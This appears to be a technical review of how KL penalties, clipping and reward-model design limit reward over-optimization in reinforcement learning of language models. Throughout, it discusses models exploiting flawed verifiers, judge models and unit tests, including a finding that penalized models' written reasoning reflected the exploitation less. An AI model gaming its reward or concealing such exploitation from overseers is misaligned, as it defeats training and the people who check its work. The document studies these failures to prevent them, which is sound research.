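The Allen Institute for AI dropped the KL penalty from its training recipe during 2025. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), published that January, reports a KL coefficient of 0.1 for a final model trained on verifiable rewards. By December, the recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) had no penalty, citing DAPO, GLM-4.5 and Liu and Chen's team as precedents. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, also follows DAPO in removing the penalty, as do *GLM-5* (2026) and the verifier trained for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests on mathematical proofs.

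| Recipe | KL coefficient | Source of the reward | Reason for omitting the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | 0.1 | Programs | (Penalty kept) |
| *DAPO* | 0 | A program | Long reasoning moves far from the start |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 0 | A program | No distribution shift, lower cost |
| *Olmo 3* | 0 | Programs and a judge model | Freer updates |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | 0 | Judge models and other evaluators | Faster improvement |
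| *AdvancedMathBench* | 0 | A judge model | – |

The argument about verifiers doesn't cover the recipes in the lower half of the table. The first recipes without a penalty relied on programs that compare answers, but later developers kept the penalty at zero even when judge models supplied some or all of the reward. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded each response from the *AdvancedMathBench* verifier on a four-step scale from 0 to 1. In *Olmo 3*, a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts are general chat, and a Qwen3 32B judge scores the responses between 0 and 1, sometimes without a reference answer.

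*Olmo 3* states that removing the penalty "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training", but gives no numbers with this claim. Its training curves show the judge's scores rising steadily while the KL divergence from the reference grows. The scores would also rise if the policy were exploiting the judge, so the curves don't show whether over-optimization occurred.

The GLM-5 team removed the penalty from the reasoning stage but later brought back a pull towards earlier models in another form. Training on one skill after another had eroded the earlier skills, so the last stage tries to recover them. For each token the policy writes, the training signal is

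$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi}$$

where the teacher is the final checkpoint of an earlier stage. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher, so the last stage minimizes a KL divergence and nothing else. It protects skills, but it is a poor defense against exploitation, since a teacher that has learned an exploit passes it on.

TMax is a 2026 recipe for training agents that operate a computer terminal. Lambert, who helped write it, reports that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets the penalty to zero. The collapses became more common when an agent took more than ten turns and didn't occur when it took fewer than five. The TMax team attributes them to drift between the policy being trained and the one generating the responses, rather than drift from the starting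 model.

Accounts differ on whether Kimi, the model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is trained with a KL penalty. Lambert says its recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 Kimi report as an example of keeping the penalty for stability. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote in June 2026 that both Kimi and DeepSeek use a penalty in the style of reverse KL or an equivalent per-token term. These accounts could be compatible if Kimi's term measures change from the old policy, which only some people would call a KL penalty. The leading closed labs don't publish whether they use a penalty, so the trend away from it can be observed only in open recipes.

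### Clipping with one update per batch

Clipping can act only if training takes more than one update from the same batch. At the first update, the policy being trained is still the policy that wrote the batch. The ratio $\rho$ between the new and old probabilities is therefore 1 for every token, which is inside any clip range, and the gradient of the clipped objective is

$$\nabla \min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\Big|_{\rho=1} = A\,\nabla\log\pi$$

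This is the gradient of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which has no clipping. If the trainers then discard the batch and collect a new one, the next update also starts at a ratio of 1. *Accelerating Inference of Masked Image Generators via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore simplifies its loss, because in fully online training "the clip is never applied".

Clipping did take effect in the DAPO runs. Each round produced 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, and training split these 8,192 responses into 16 groups with one update per group, so clipping could affect every update after the first. The tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. The team thought the limit was holding back unusual but useful tokens, since a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 in one round, while one at 0.9 could rise all the way to 1. They raised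 the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which kept the output more varied, and *GLM-5* and *AdvancedMathBench* use the same values. These recipes removed the KL penalty and also loosened clipping. At the new limit, a token's probability could nominally rise from one in 10,000 to 0.9 in 37 rounds instead of 50.

*GLM-5* lists this clip range too, but describes its reasoning stage as "entirely on-policy". If that means one update per batch, the clip range has no effect. Another limit in the same formula still applies, and it drops a token from the update when the program that generates responses and the program that computes gradients assign it probabilities that differ by more than a factor of two. *Olmo 3* handles the same mismatch by weighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a maximum. As Lambert explains, this cap limits the weight only from above, so the weight can fall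 freely below 1. Neither method measures how far the model has moved from its starting point.

The runs that Ackermann and colleagues did without a KL penalty made only one update per batch, so clipping didn't limit them either. The next table compares them with DAPO and the unpenalized runs of Gao and colleagues, which had clipping.

| No KL penalty | Clipping active | Clipping inactive |
|---|---|---|
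| A program checks the answer | *DAPO*: contest accuracy rose from near 0 to 50% | Ackermann and colleagues: accuracy on school math rose from 37.5% to 72.9% |
| A neural network supplies the reward | Gao and colleagues: gold reward rose, then fell | Ackermann and colleagues: accuracy on school math fell from 37.5% to 1.9% |

With or without clipping, training succeeded in the top row and led to over-optimization in the bottom row. The four experiments differ in models, tasks and length, so this is not a controlled test, although the two on the right differ only in how correctness was checked. The bottom left cell is direct evidence against the claim that clipping prevents exploitation.

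Theory gives the same answer for small updates. *Rate or Fate?* models training with a verifier that makes random errors, and follows the log odds $\ell$ of a bad answer over time. As the learning rate shrinks, every ratio approaches 1, so clipping with a fixed range drops out of the equations to leading order. A KL penalty stays in. In its simplest form it adds the term

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = -\beta\,(\ell - \ell_{\text{ref}})$$

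which pulls the odds of a bad answer back towards their value under the reference, faster when $\beta$ is larger. Clipping has no such term because it contains no information about where training began. If the verifier rewards bad answers more than good ones, a clipped policy moves towards bad answers just as an unclipped one does.

### Experiments that vary the two limits

Practical guides describe clipping and the KL penalty as remedies for different problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns in its table of PPO settings that too wide a clip range causes instability, while too small a KL coefficient causes reward hacking. It gives typical values of 0.2 for the clip range and 0.01 to 0.1 for the KL coefficient.

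There is good evidence that clipping helps keep training stable. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GRPO with simpler versions of it, all without a KL penalty. Removing the correction for old data made almost no difference as long as clipping remained, but plain REINFORCE, which has no clipping, collapsed. Clipping could make this difference only because the runs trained on responses from an older policy, so the ratios had moved away from 1. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) compared benchmark accuracy across several clip ranges on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with upper limits up to 0.6. Experiments like these help trainers choose a clip range, but they don't show what clipping does when the reward has a flaw the policy can exploit.

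Very few experiments vary the clip range and the KL coefficient separately and also look for exploitation. *ODIN* (2024) comes closest. It trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, against a reward model that favored long answers. The reward model agreed with people 86.8% of the time when they had preferred the longer of two answers, but only 39.3% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. *ODIN* ran many combinations of settings, had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with the original model's, and plotted the policy's score against its average answer length. For each setting, it took the best score that any run reached at a given length, reasoning that a higher score at the same length is more likely to be a real improvement.

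A larger KL coefficient stopped answers from growing too long, but it also kept the policy close to the original model and lowered its score. A narrower clip range raised the best scores by about 2.5 points, a net gain of seven or eight wins on the 300 test prompts. With a cap on the reward as well, the KL coefficient had only a marginal effect and the best clip range became hard to predict.

They then varied how much old data each update used. Runs with more old data produced longer answers, and near the original length they scored lower than runs that used each batch for a single update. They had expected old data to reduce exploitation, because a policy that had not yet learned the exploit would rarely produce it. Clipping was inactive in the single-update runs. The results suggest that clipping repairs some of the damage from reusing a batch, and that using each batch only once avoids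 the damage altogether.

*ODIN* therefore provides weak evidence that clipping reduces exploitation, and no evidence that clipping alone is enough. Each comparison takes the best results over many other settings, so it doesn't isolate what clipping does when the KL coefficient is zero. A narrower clipping range also slows training, which could produce the same gain. GPT-4 favors long answers too. Length is also only one of the things a policy can exploit.

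The biggest improvement came from changing the reward model. The new model had two outputs, one trained to track response length and the other trained not to, and only the second was used in reinforcement learning. From about 210 tokens upwards, the resulting policies scored higher at every length than the best policies trained on the ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary runs had a larger search over settings and additions such as a length penalty. Human raters also preferred the policies trained with the new model.

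### Other reasons why unpenalized runs succeed

If clipping doesn't explain why training without a KL penalty succeeds, the best-supported explanation is a reliable verifier, because Ackermann's runs ended very differently when graded by a program than when graded by a judge. The need for a reliable verifier also limits how far the success generalizes. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) observes that advances in this kind of training have largely stayed within domains where answers are easy to check. Even a program offers little protection if its checks are flawed. UK AISI found that models in coding runs learned to exploit flawed tests both with and without a small KL penalty, and that the penalized models' written reasoning reflected the exploitation less.

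Small learning rates help too. The DAPO team used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and the *AdvancedMathBench* team used half that. With AdamW, the optimizer in both cases, one update moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate, so 1,000 updates in the same direction at DAPO's rate would move it by about 0.001. In the multiplication experiments of Li and colleagues, raising the learning rate was enough to turn a minor exploit into a dominant one. But a small learning rate only slows the policy's movement, and a long enough run can still reach the exploit.

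Problems may not show up in short runs for the same reason. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a rule-based reward and neither clipping nor a KL penalty. They grouped the test questions by how often the original model had answered questions of that type correctly. Accuracy rose in every group for the first 250 steps, but by step 1,000 it had fallen in four of the five. In the second hardest group it fell from 39.0% to 37.6%, while on the easiest questions it rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest questions continued to rise, and final overall accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 54.8% without it.

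Ackermann and colleagues count this as a form of reward hacking, in which the policy sacrifices performance on hard questions to earn reward on easy ones. This is a loose use of the term, since the verifier made no mistakes and the policy still answered more questions correctly than before training. The comparison shows that an accurate verifier doesn't guarantee steady improvement. It can't show whether a KL penalty would have helped, because no run used one.

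Finally, reinforcement learning seems to stay fairly close to its starting point even without a constraint. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which Lambert summarizes, finds that among the many policies that can solve a new task, training on the policy's own responses tends to reach one with a small KL divergence from the original. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates text from elsewhere, tends to end up further away at the same level of performance. This difference came entirely from using the policy's own responses, and whether training also made bad responses less likely had no discernible effect. The divergence, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier abilities, with an $R^2$ of 0.96.

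This fits how the algorithm works, since training can only reinforce responses that the policy already produces and so usually builds on something the original model occasionally did. The finding is also compatible with the DAPO team's remark that reasoning models move far from their starting point. *RL's Razor* compares policies that solve the same task, and even the nearest solution to a hard task may be far from the original model.

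A tendency to stay close to the original model can reduce forgetting without reducing exploitation. Suppose the original model solves a hard coding problem once in 1,000 tries, but once in 20 tries writes an exploit that passes the tests without solving the problem. Both earn full reward. Always giving the correct solution would require a KL divergence of $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, while always giving the exploit would require only $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats. Training on the policy's own responses would also sample the exploit 50 times as often as the solution at the start, and would reinforce it each time.

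## How the coefficient, the estimator and the reference change the penalty's effect

Two training recipes with the same KL coefficient can restrain the policy very differently. The formula for estimating the divergence and its place in the code determine which divergence the penalty limits, and one common mistake removes the penalty entirely.

### Three estimators

The usual estimators come from a blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of PPO. For a sampled response $y$, let $\delta = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. Then

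$$k_1 = -\ln\delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln\delta)^2, \qquad k_3 = \delta - 1 - \ln\delta$$

The first estimator is the log-ratio from the definition of KL divergence, so its average over the policy's responses equals the divergence exactly. The third adds $\delta - 1$ to the first. This term averages to zero because the reference's probabilities sum to 1, so the third estimator's average also equals the divergence. The second approximates the divergence well when the two policies are close.

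In the earlier two-response example, the reference gives the plain answer 90% of the time and the flattering one 10%. The table shows the estimators for a policy that gives each answer half the time.

| Response | δ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.8 | −0.59 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Flattering | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Average | 1 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Both k1 and k3 average to the true 0.51 nats, but k3 varies less from one response to the next, so it usually gives a better estimate from a small sample.

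That advantage can disappear when the policy has become much narrower than the reference. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, drew 10,000 samples from a narrow normal distribution to estimate its divergence from a wide one. The true value was 1.13 nats. In four attempts, k1 gave 1.13 every time, while k3 gave between 0.66 and 0.98. Someone who monitors k3 could therefore underestimate how far a collapsing policy has moved.

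### The gradient of each form

Trainers can subtract the KL estimate from each response's reward, treating it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. PPO usually subtracts k1 from the reward, and GRPO adds k3 to the loss.

Either way, the penalty's gradient is an average of $c(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)$ over the policy's responses, where $c(y)$ is a number that can be called the pull. A response with a higher pull than average becomes less probable. To find the pull that the KL penalty is supposed to have, differentiate the divergence itself:

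$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y)\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\right]$$

The 1 drops out because probabilities sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. This leaves the log-ratio, k1, as the correct weight in the gradient.

Subtracting k1 from the reward gives exactly this pull. Using k1 as a loss does not, because the derivative of $\ln\pi - \ln\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $\nabla\ln\pi$. Every response gets a pull of 1 whatever the reference, and the average effect is zero. Using k2 as a loss gives the correct pull, since the derivative of half a square is the quantity itself times its derivative.

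With k3 as a loss, the pull is $1 - \delta$. The 1 again averages out, which leaves

$$-\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\ln\pi(y) = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is averaged over the reference's responses instead of the policy's. Most papers call this divergence the forward KL and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the reverse KL.

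| Form | Pull on a response | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −ln δ | Limits reverse KL, as intended |
| k1 as a loss | 1 | None, only noise |
| k2 as a loss | −ln δ | Limits reverse KL, as intended |
| k3 as a loss | 1 − δ | Limits forward KL |
| k3 in the reward | δ − 1 − ln δ | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

The last form is the most dangerous. Its penalty is never negative and is large for responses that the policy gives much less often than the reference does, so it can make those responses even rarer.

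Tang and Munos (2025) independently derived the results for all three estimators as losses in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Liu and colleagues describe k3, when used as a loss, as a first-order approximation to the correct penalty. This is compatible with the forward-KL result because $1-\delta$ is close to $-\ln\delta$ when $\delta$ is near 1. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) adds that putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient. For k3, the pulls from the reward and the loss add up to $(\delta - 1 - \ln\delta) + (1 - \delta) = -\ln\delta$.

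### The pull on a rare exploit

The two directions of the KL divergence are nearly equal while the policy is close to the reference, but they differ greatly on the responses that matter most for exploitation.

| Policy's probability relative to the reference's | Pull with k1 in the reward | Pull with k3 as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | −4.6 | −99 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
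| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.9999 |

When training makes an exploit 10,000 times more likely than it was under the reference, k1 in the reward subtracts about $9.2\beta$ from the exploit's effective reward, while k3 as a loss subtracts just under $\beta$. The k3 form never subtracts more than $\beta$, however rare the response was under the reference. At $\beta = 0.05$, an exploit that earns a reward of 1 keeps at least 0.95 under k3.

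The forward KL also barely depends on how rare an exploit was under the reference. Suppose a policy gives an exploit half the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. The reverse KL is 6.2 nats if the exploit had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, and 9.7 nats if it had a one-in-a-billion chance. The forward KL is 0.69 nats in both cases.

Tang and Munos give the policy that training with k3 as a loss converges to:

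$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In a simulation with 100 possible responses, training approached this policy rather than the Bayesian posterior. The next table compares the two for the earlier example with a good answer, a weak answer and a one-in-a-thousand exploit.

| Penalty at β = 1 | Good | Weak | Exploit | Average true reward |
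|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 72.4% | 26.6% | 1.1% | 0.71 |
| k3 as a loss | 25.0% | 16.6% | 58.4% | −0.33 |

With k3 as a loss, $\beta$ would have to be about 2.6 to bring the exploit back to 1.1%, and the true reward would then be 0.57. If the exploit had a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference, k1 in the reward would keep it to about one in 100 million, but with k3 as a loss the policy would still produce it 58% of the time. Training would probably never sample such a response, but if it did, the penalty would do little to stop it from becoming common. GRPO's form of the penalty therefore mostly loses the protection described in the Bayesian account, where a response stays rare because it is improbable under the reference.

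The forward KL is better at preserving ordinary responses, because it becomes infinite if the policy gives any of them zero probability. In the two-response example at $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under k3 as a loss still gives the plain answer 9% of the time, compared with 0.04% under the usual penalty. In practice this protection is noisy, because a response that has become 10,000 times rarer gets a pull of −9,999, but only in the few batches where it appears.

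### Tokens, stale samples and reward scaling

These calculations treat a whole response as one choice, but most code applies the loss token by token. Suppose a response is about 10,000 times likelier under the policy than under the reference because each of its ten tokens is 2.5 times likelier. As a token-level loss, k2 gives each token a pull of 0.92 and k3 gives it 0.60, so spreading the change over many tokens narrows the gap between k2 and k3. But k1 in the reward subtracts the whole response's log-ratio, so each token can get a pull of 9.2. The equivalence between k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss therefore holds for whole responses but not for separate tokens.

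Tang and Munos explain that a token-level loss does not account for how each token affects the ones after it. If the policy and the reference are equally likely to produce an opening phrase, but the phrase leads the policy into text that the reference would rarely produce, the full gradient makes the phrase less likely, while a token-level loss leaves its probability unchanged.

Another error arises when the samples come from an older policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO should then multiply its k3 term by $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the ratio that corrects for the difference between the two policies. The omission matters even when $w$ equals 1, because $w$ still has a gradient:

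$$\nabla(w\,k_3) = w\left(k_3 + 1 - \delta\right)\nabla\ln\pi = -w\ln\delta\;\nabla\ln\pi$$

When k3 is used as a loss, it needs the importance weight to give the gradient of the reverse KL, because without that weight it gives the gradient of the forward KL instead.

GRPO also changes the effective coefficient from prompt to prompt. It divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, $s$, but doesn't divide the KL term. This has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$. If the rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.01, the effective coefficient is a hundredth of $\beta$. Liu and colleagues give an example in which rewards of 0.99999 and 1.00001 become −0.87 and +0.87 after the division. With a reward model, that could turn meaningless differences in score into strong training signals while the penalty stays the same.

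### What the experiments measured

The experiments on language models mostly confirm the algebra, but they measured accuracy, stability and distance from the reference, not reward exploitation. Their reinforcement learning runs used tasks with checkable answers, where exploits are harder to find than with a reward model.

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on 7,300 math problems with $\beta = 0.5$ and one update per batch. The table gives average accuracy on math benchmarks and on general reasoning benchmarks.

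| Model and benchmarks | Before RL | No penalty | k1 as a loss | k2 as a loss | k3 as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, math | 16.0% | 31.3% | 30.9% | 24.0% | 24.1% |
| 1.5B, general | 3.3% | 28.7% | 25.3% | 6.8% | 8.3% |
| 7B, math | 19.0% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 29.6% | 31.4% |
| 7B, general | 15.4% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 24.5% | 25.5% |

Using k1 as a loss had much the same effect as using no penalty, as the derivation predicts. In the 7B run, the policy even ended further from the reference than it did without a penalty, which the researchers attribute to the noise k1 adds. The k2 runs were more stable than the k3 runs and stayed closer to the reference, so the researchers recommend k2. But both penalties lowered math scores by at least 7 points and general reasoning scores by much more, so the results support k2 only for someone who already wants to restrain the policy strongly.

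Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from MATH, with coefficients from 0.05 to 1. With k1 as a loss, training was unstable at two of the four coefficients for Qwen and three of the four for Llama. When they took four updates per batch, the Qwen runs collapsed at every coefficient. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. The two common forms, k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss, were stable. Averaging their accuracy over two math tests and three college science tests gives these figures:

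| Model | β | k1 in the reward | k3 as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.05 | 51.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 45.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.05 | 53.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 50.4% | 48.4% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that correct gradients produce better models. However, they compared the two forms at the same coefficient, which does not necessarily make the penalties equally strong. For both models, k3 as a loss at 0.05 did about as well as k1 in the reward at 0.1. Much of the difference might therefore disappear if the coefficient were tuned separately for each form.

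Their test of combined placement is more convincing because it used k3 throughout. At $\beta = 0.1$, using k3 in both the reward and the loss, rather than in the loss alone, raised Qwen's accuracy from 37% to 45% in physics, from 28% to 41% in chemistry and from 44% to 59% in biology. But combining the two may also have changed the strength of the penalty.

The same researchers trained on responses up to ten updates old, with a coefficient of only 0.005. Both common forms of the KL penalty stabilized runs that were unstable without one. This benefit is unrelated to faults in the reward.

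Tang and Munos tested how much the direction matters at different distances. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH at $\beta = 0.001$, k3 as a loss reached about the same reward at each KL distance as the correct gradient. They then trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimizing the KL divergence between the two, which started far apart. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 as a loss reduced it only a little. Ordinary training on math may therefore not reveal this weakness, which would matter once a policy has moved far towards an exploit.

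Zhang and colleagues compared the two directions with the correct weights. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 13,900 math problems and reported the best accuracy each run reached on two years of the AIME contest.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.0% | 40.6% |
| DAPO | 57.4% | 47.4% |
| Differentiable loss, forward KL | 61.8% | 48.7% |
| Differentiable loss, reverse KL | 52.6% | 49.4% |
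| REINFORCE-style loss, forward KL | 59.6% | 50.3% |
| REINFORCE-style loss, reverse KL | 57.8% | 52.1% |

Forward KL did better on the 2024 contest and reverse KL on the 2025 one, so neither direction has a clear advantage in accuracy. The comparison also provides little evidence about a penalty towards a fixed reference, because the runs measured divergence from a periodically updated policy and used a coefficient of 0.0001. At that value, the reverse KL penalty would subtract only about 0.0009 from the reward for a response that had become 10,000 times more likely.

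### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

With a fixed coefficient, the penalty per unit of KL divergence stays the same, so how far the policy moves from the reference depends on the scale of the proxy reward. Doubling that scale moves the policy as far as halving the coefficient would. An adaptive coefficient changes during training to keep the policy near a target distance, so rescaling the reward makes little difference to where the policy settles.

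The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used works like a thermostat. After each batch it compares the measured divergence, $D_t$, with the target, $D^*$, as Lambert sets out:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \quad \text{where } e = \frac{D_t}{D^*} - 1, \text{ limited to between } -0.2 \text{ and } 0.2$$

Suppose the target is 10 nats, the measured divergence is 16, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The relative error is 0.6, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2% to 0.102. PPO's original adaptive rule would have doubled it. Ziegler's controller can raise $\beta$ by at most 2% per batch, so doubling it takes at least 35 batches. During that time, a policy that has just found an exploit can keep moving away from the reference.

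Lambert notes that runs with different random seeds end up at the same distance, which makes experiments easier to compare. For preventing exploitation, the drawback is that the controller also increases the distance when it is below the target. If the policy settles below the target, at 6 nats, because it has run out of useful improvements, the controller lowers $\beta$ until the policy moves further from the reference. A target beyond the peak of the hacking curve would therefore pull a good policy past the peak. Recent recipes mostly use a small fixed coefficient or none.

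In published sweeps, the coefficient that works best depends on the reward. With checkable answers, smaller coefficients have usually worked better. In the stable runs of Shah and colleagues, accuracy on held-out MATH problems rose as $\beta$ fell, and Zhang and colleagues got better contest results at 0.0001 than at 0.001. With learned reward models, a coefficient can be too small. In Ono's experiments 0.01 was too weak, and Coste needed 0.2 with a single reward model.

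These coefficient values don't transfer directly between recipes, because the same value has different effects with different estimators, placements and reward scales. None of these studies tested the main prediction about exploits with a sweep that measured true reward for both k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss, at equal distances from the reference.

### Which reference, and how many

The penalty preserves the reference's behavior on the training prompts, including its faults. Shah's Qwen model scored 43.0% on a set of 500 MATH problems without a chat template, the standard formatting for conversations, but only 26.3% with it. The training runs used the template, so the penalty held the policy close to the weaker behavior. Raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.1 with k1 in the reward lowered Qwen's score by 6.8 points on average and Llama's by 3.4. Before training, Llama averaged 35% with the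 template and Qwen 16%, which is consistent with the idea that a stronger penalty lowers scores more when the reference is worse, though two models aren't enough to establish it.

A poor starting model may also explain part of the damage in Liu's experiments. The 7B model averaged only 15.4% on general reasoning before reinforcement learning. Training raised that to 54.1% without a penalty, but only to 24.5% with k2 as a loss. The model had much to gain by moving far from that reference, and resetting the reference is one way to allow this while keeping a penalty.

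Trainers can also use several references at once. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) considers a weighted sum of reverse KL penalties, with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, and proves that the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)\prod_i \pi_{\text{ref},i}(y)^{\alpha_i}$$

The weighted geometric mean of the references replaces the single reference in the Bayesian formula. A special case is the penalty that He et al. apply towards both the reference and the old policy.

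A geometric mean gives a lot of influence to the model that assigns a response the lowest probability. Suppose one reference gives an exploit a one-in-100 chance and another gives it a one-in-a-million chance. With equal weights, their geometric mean before rescaling is one in 10,000, whereas their ordinary average is about one in 200. If any reference gives the exploit zero probability, the optimal policy never produces it.

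Combining forward KL penalties gives the ordinary average of the references instead, because each penalty averages over its own reference's responses. A second reference then does much less to suppress an exploit to which the first gives high probability.

Extra references therefore help most under the reverse KL, and only when their faults differ. If every reference produces flattering responses 10% of the time, their geometric mean does too. Each additional reference also increases the compute needed for training.

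## Whether distance from the reference is the right thing to limit

Estimators, coefficients and extra references change how trainers measure distance from the reference policy, but none measures how wrong the reward is. When a common exploit and a rare good answer earn the same proxy reward, the KL penalty favors the exploit, as in the earlier example of the hard coding problem. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) argues on similar grounds that the penalty is too lenient towards some policies and too strict towards others.

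Trainers can detect some of a reward model's errors by using its training data, without measuring distance from the reference policy. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired each response that a policy wrote during training with one from the initial model, then checked whether the proxy reward model picked the same winner as a gold reward model. The two agreed 75.9% of the time when every token was plausible given the proxy's training data, but only 58.1% of the time when some token was not. Two repetitions gave 71.6% against 62.3%, and 74.8% against 59.0%. These figures don't show whether KL distance would have separated the responses equally well.

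### Making the reward model pessimistic

Xu and colleagues correct the reward model before training the policy. Their method, PET (short for pessimistic reward fine-tuning), lowers the scores of high-scoring responses as far as the human comparisons allow. It solves

$$\min_r \max_\pi \left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\right) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the reward model's error in predicting which responses people preferred, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that error. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to score as far above the reference as possible, and adjusts the reward model to shrink this lead while still fitting the preference data.

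Training two networks against each other is often unstable. PET avoids this by letting $\pi$ be only a best-of-n policy, which the paper calls rejection sampling. Among all ways of choosing one response from $n$ samples, taking the one that $r$ scores highest gives the highest average $r$. Sampling therefore solves the inner problem, and only the reward model needs training. Each step has three parts:

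1. For each prompt in a batch, draw 64 responses from the initial model and keep the one with the highest score under the current reward model.
2. Draw one more response from the reference policy, and subtract its score from the first response's score.
3. Add $\lambda$ times the prediction error on a batch of human comparisons, and adjust the reward model to reduce the total.

Suppose people prefer a good summary to an ordinary one 75% of the time, which an accurate reward model represents as a gap of 1.1 points. An odd summary that appears in no comparison scores higher than both. PET can lower the odd summary's score without making any prediction worse, so it keeps lowering it until best-of-n stops choosing that summary. Lowering the good summary's score does make predictions worse. If all the comparisons were between the good summary and the ordinary one, the gap would settle at 0.62 points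 with $\lambda = 10$, the value used in the experiments. The good summary would still score higher than the ordinary one, but by less than the accurate 1.1 points.

Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting best-of-n policy has nearly as much true reward as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover well. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward model could represent the true reward exactly. The earlier argument about distribution shift relied on a reward model too simple to do so, which is one of the main reasons to expect errors, and PET's guarantee does not cover that case.

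The experiments used Pythia 1B for every model on the Reddit summarization task, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the judge. With best-of-64 sampling, replacing the ordinary reward model with the pessimistic one raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. The gain was 9.8 points with 16 samples and 2.6 points with 128.

They then trained policies with PPO on both reward models, with and without a KL penalty. The initial model's win rate was 25.6%.

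| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL (nats) | Win rate without | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The ordinary reward model needed the KL penalty, while the pessimistic one gave better results without it. The policy 114 nats from the reference was as good as one only 9 nats away, so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean the policy is exploiting the reward. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended only on distance, but their runs used a single proxy, and a different reward model can change how good a policy is at a given distance.

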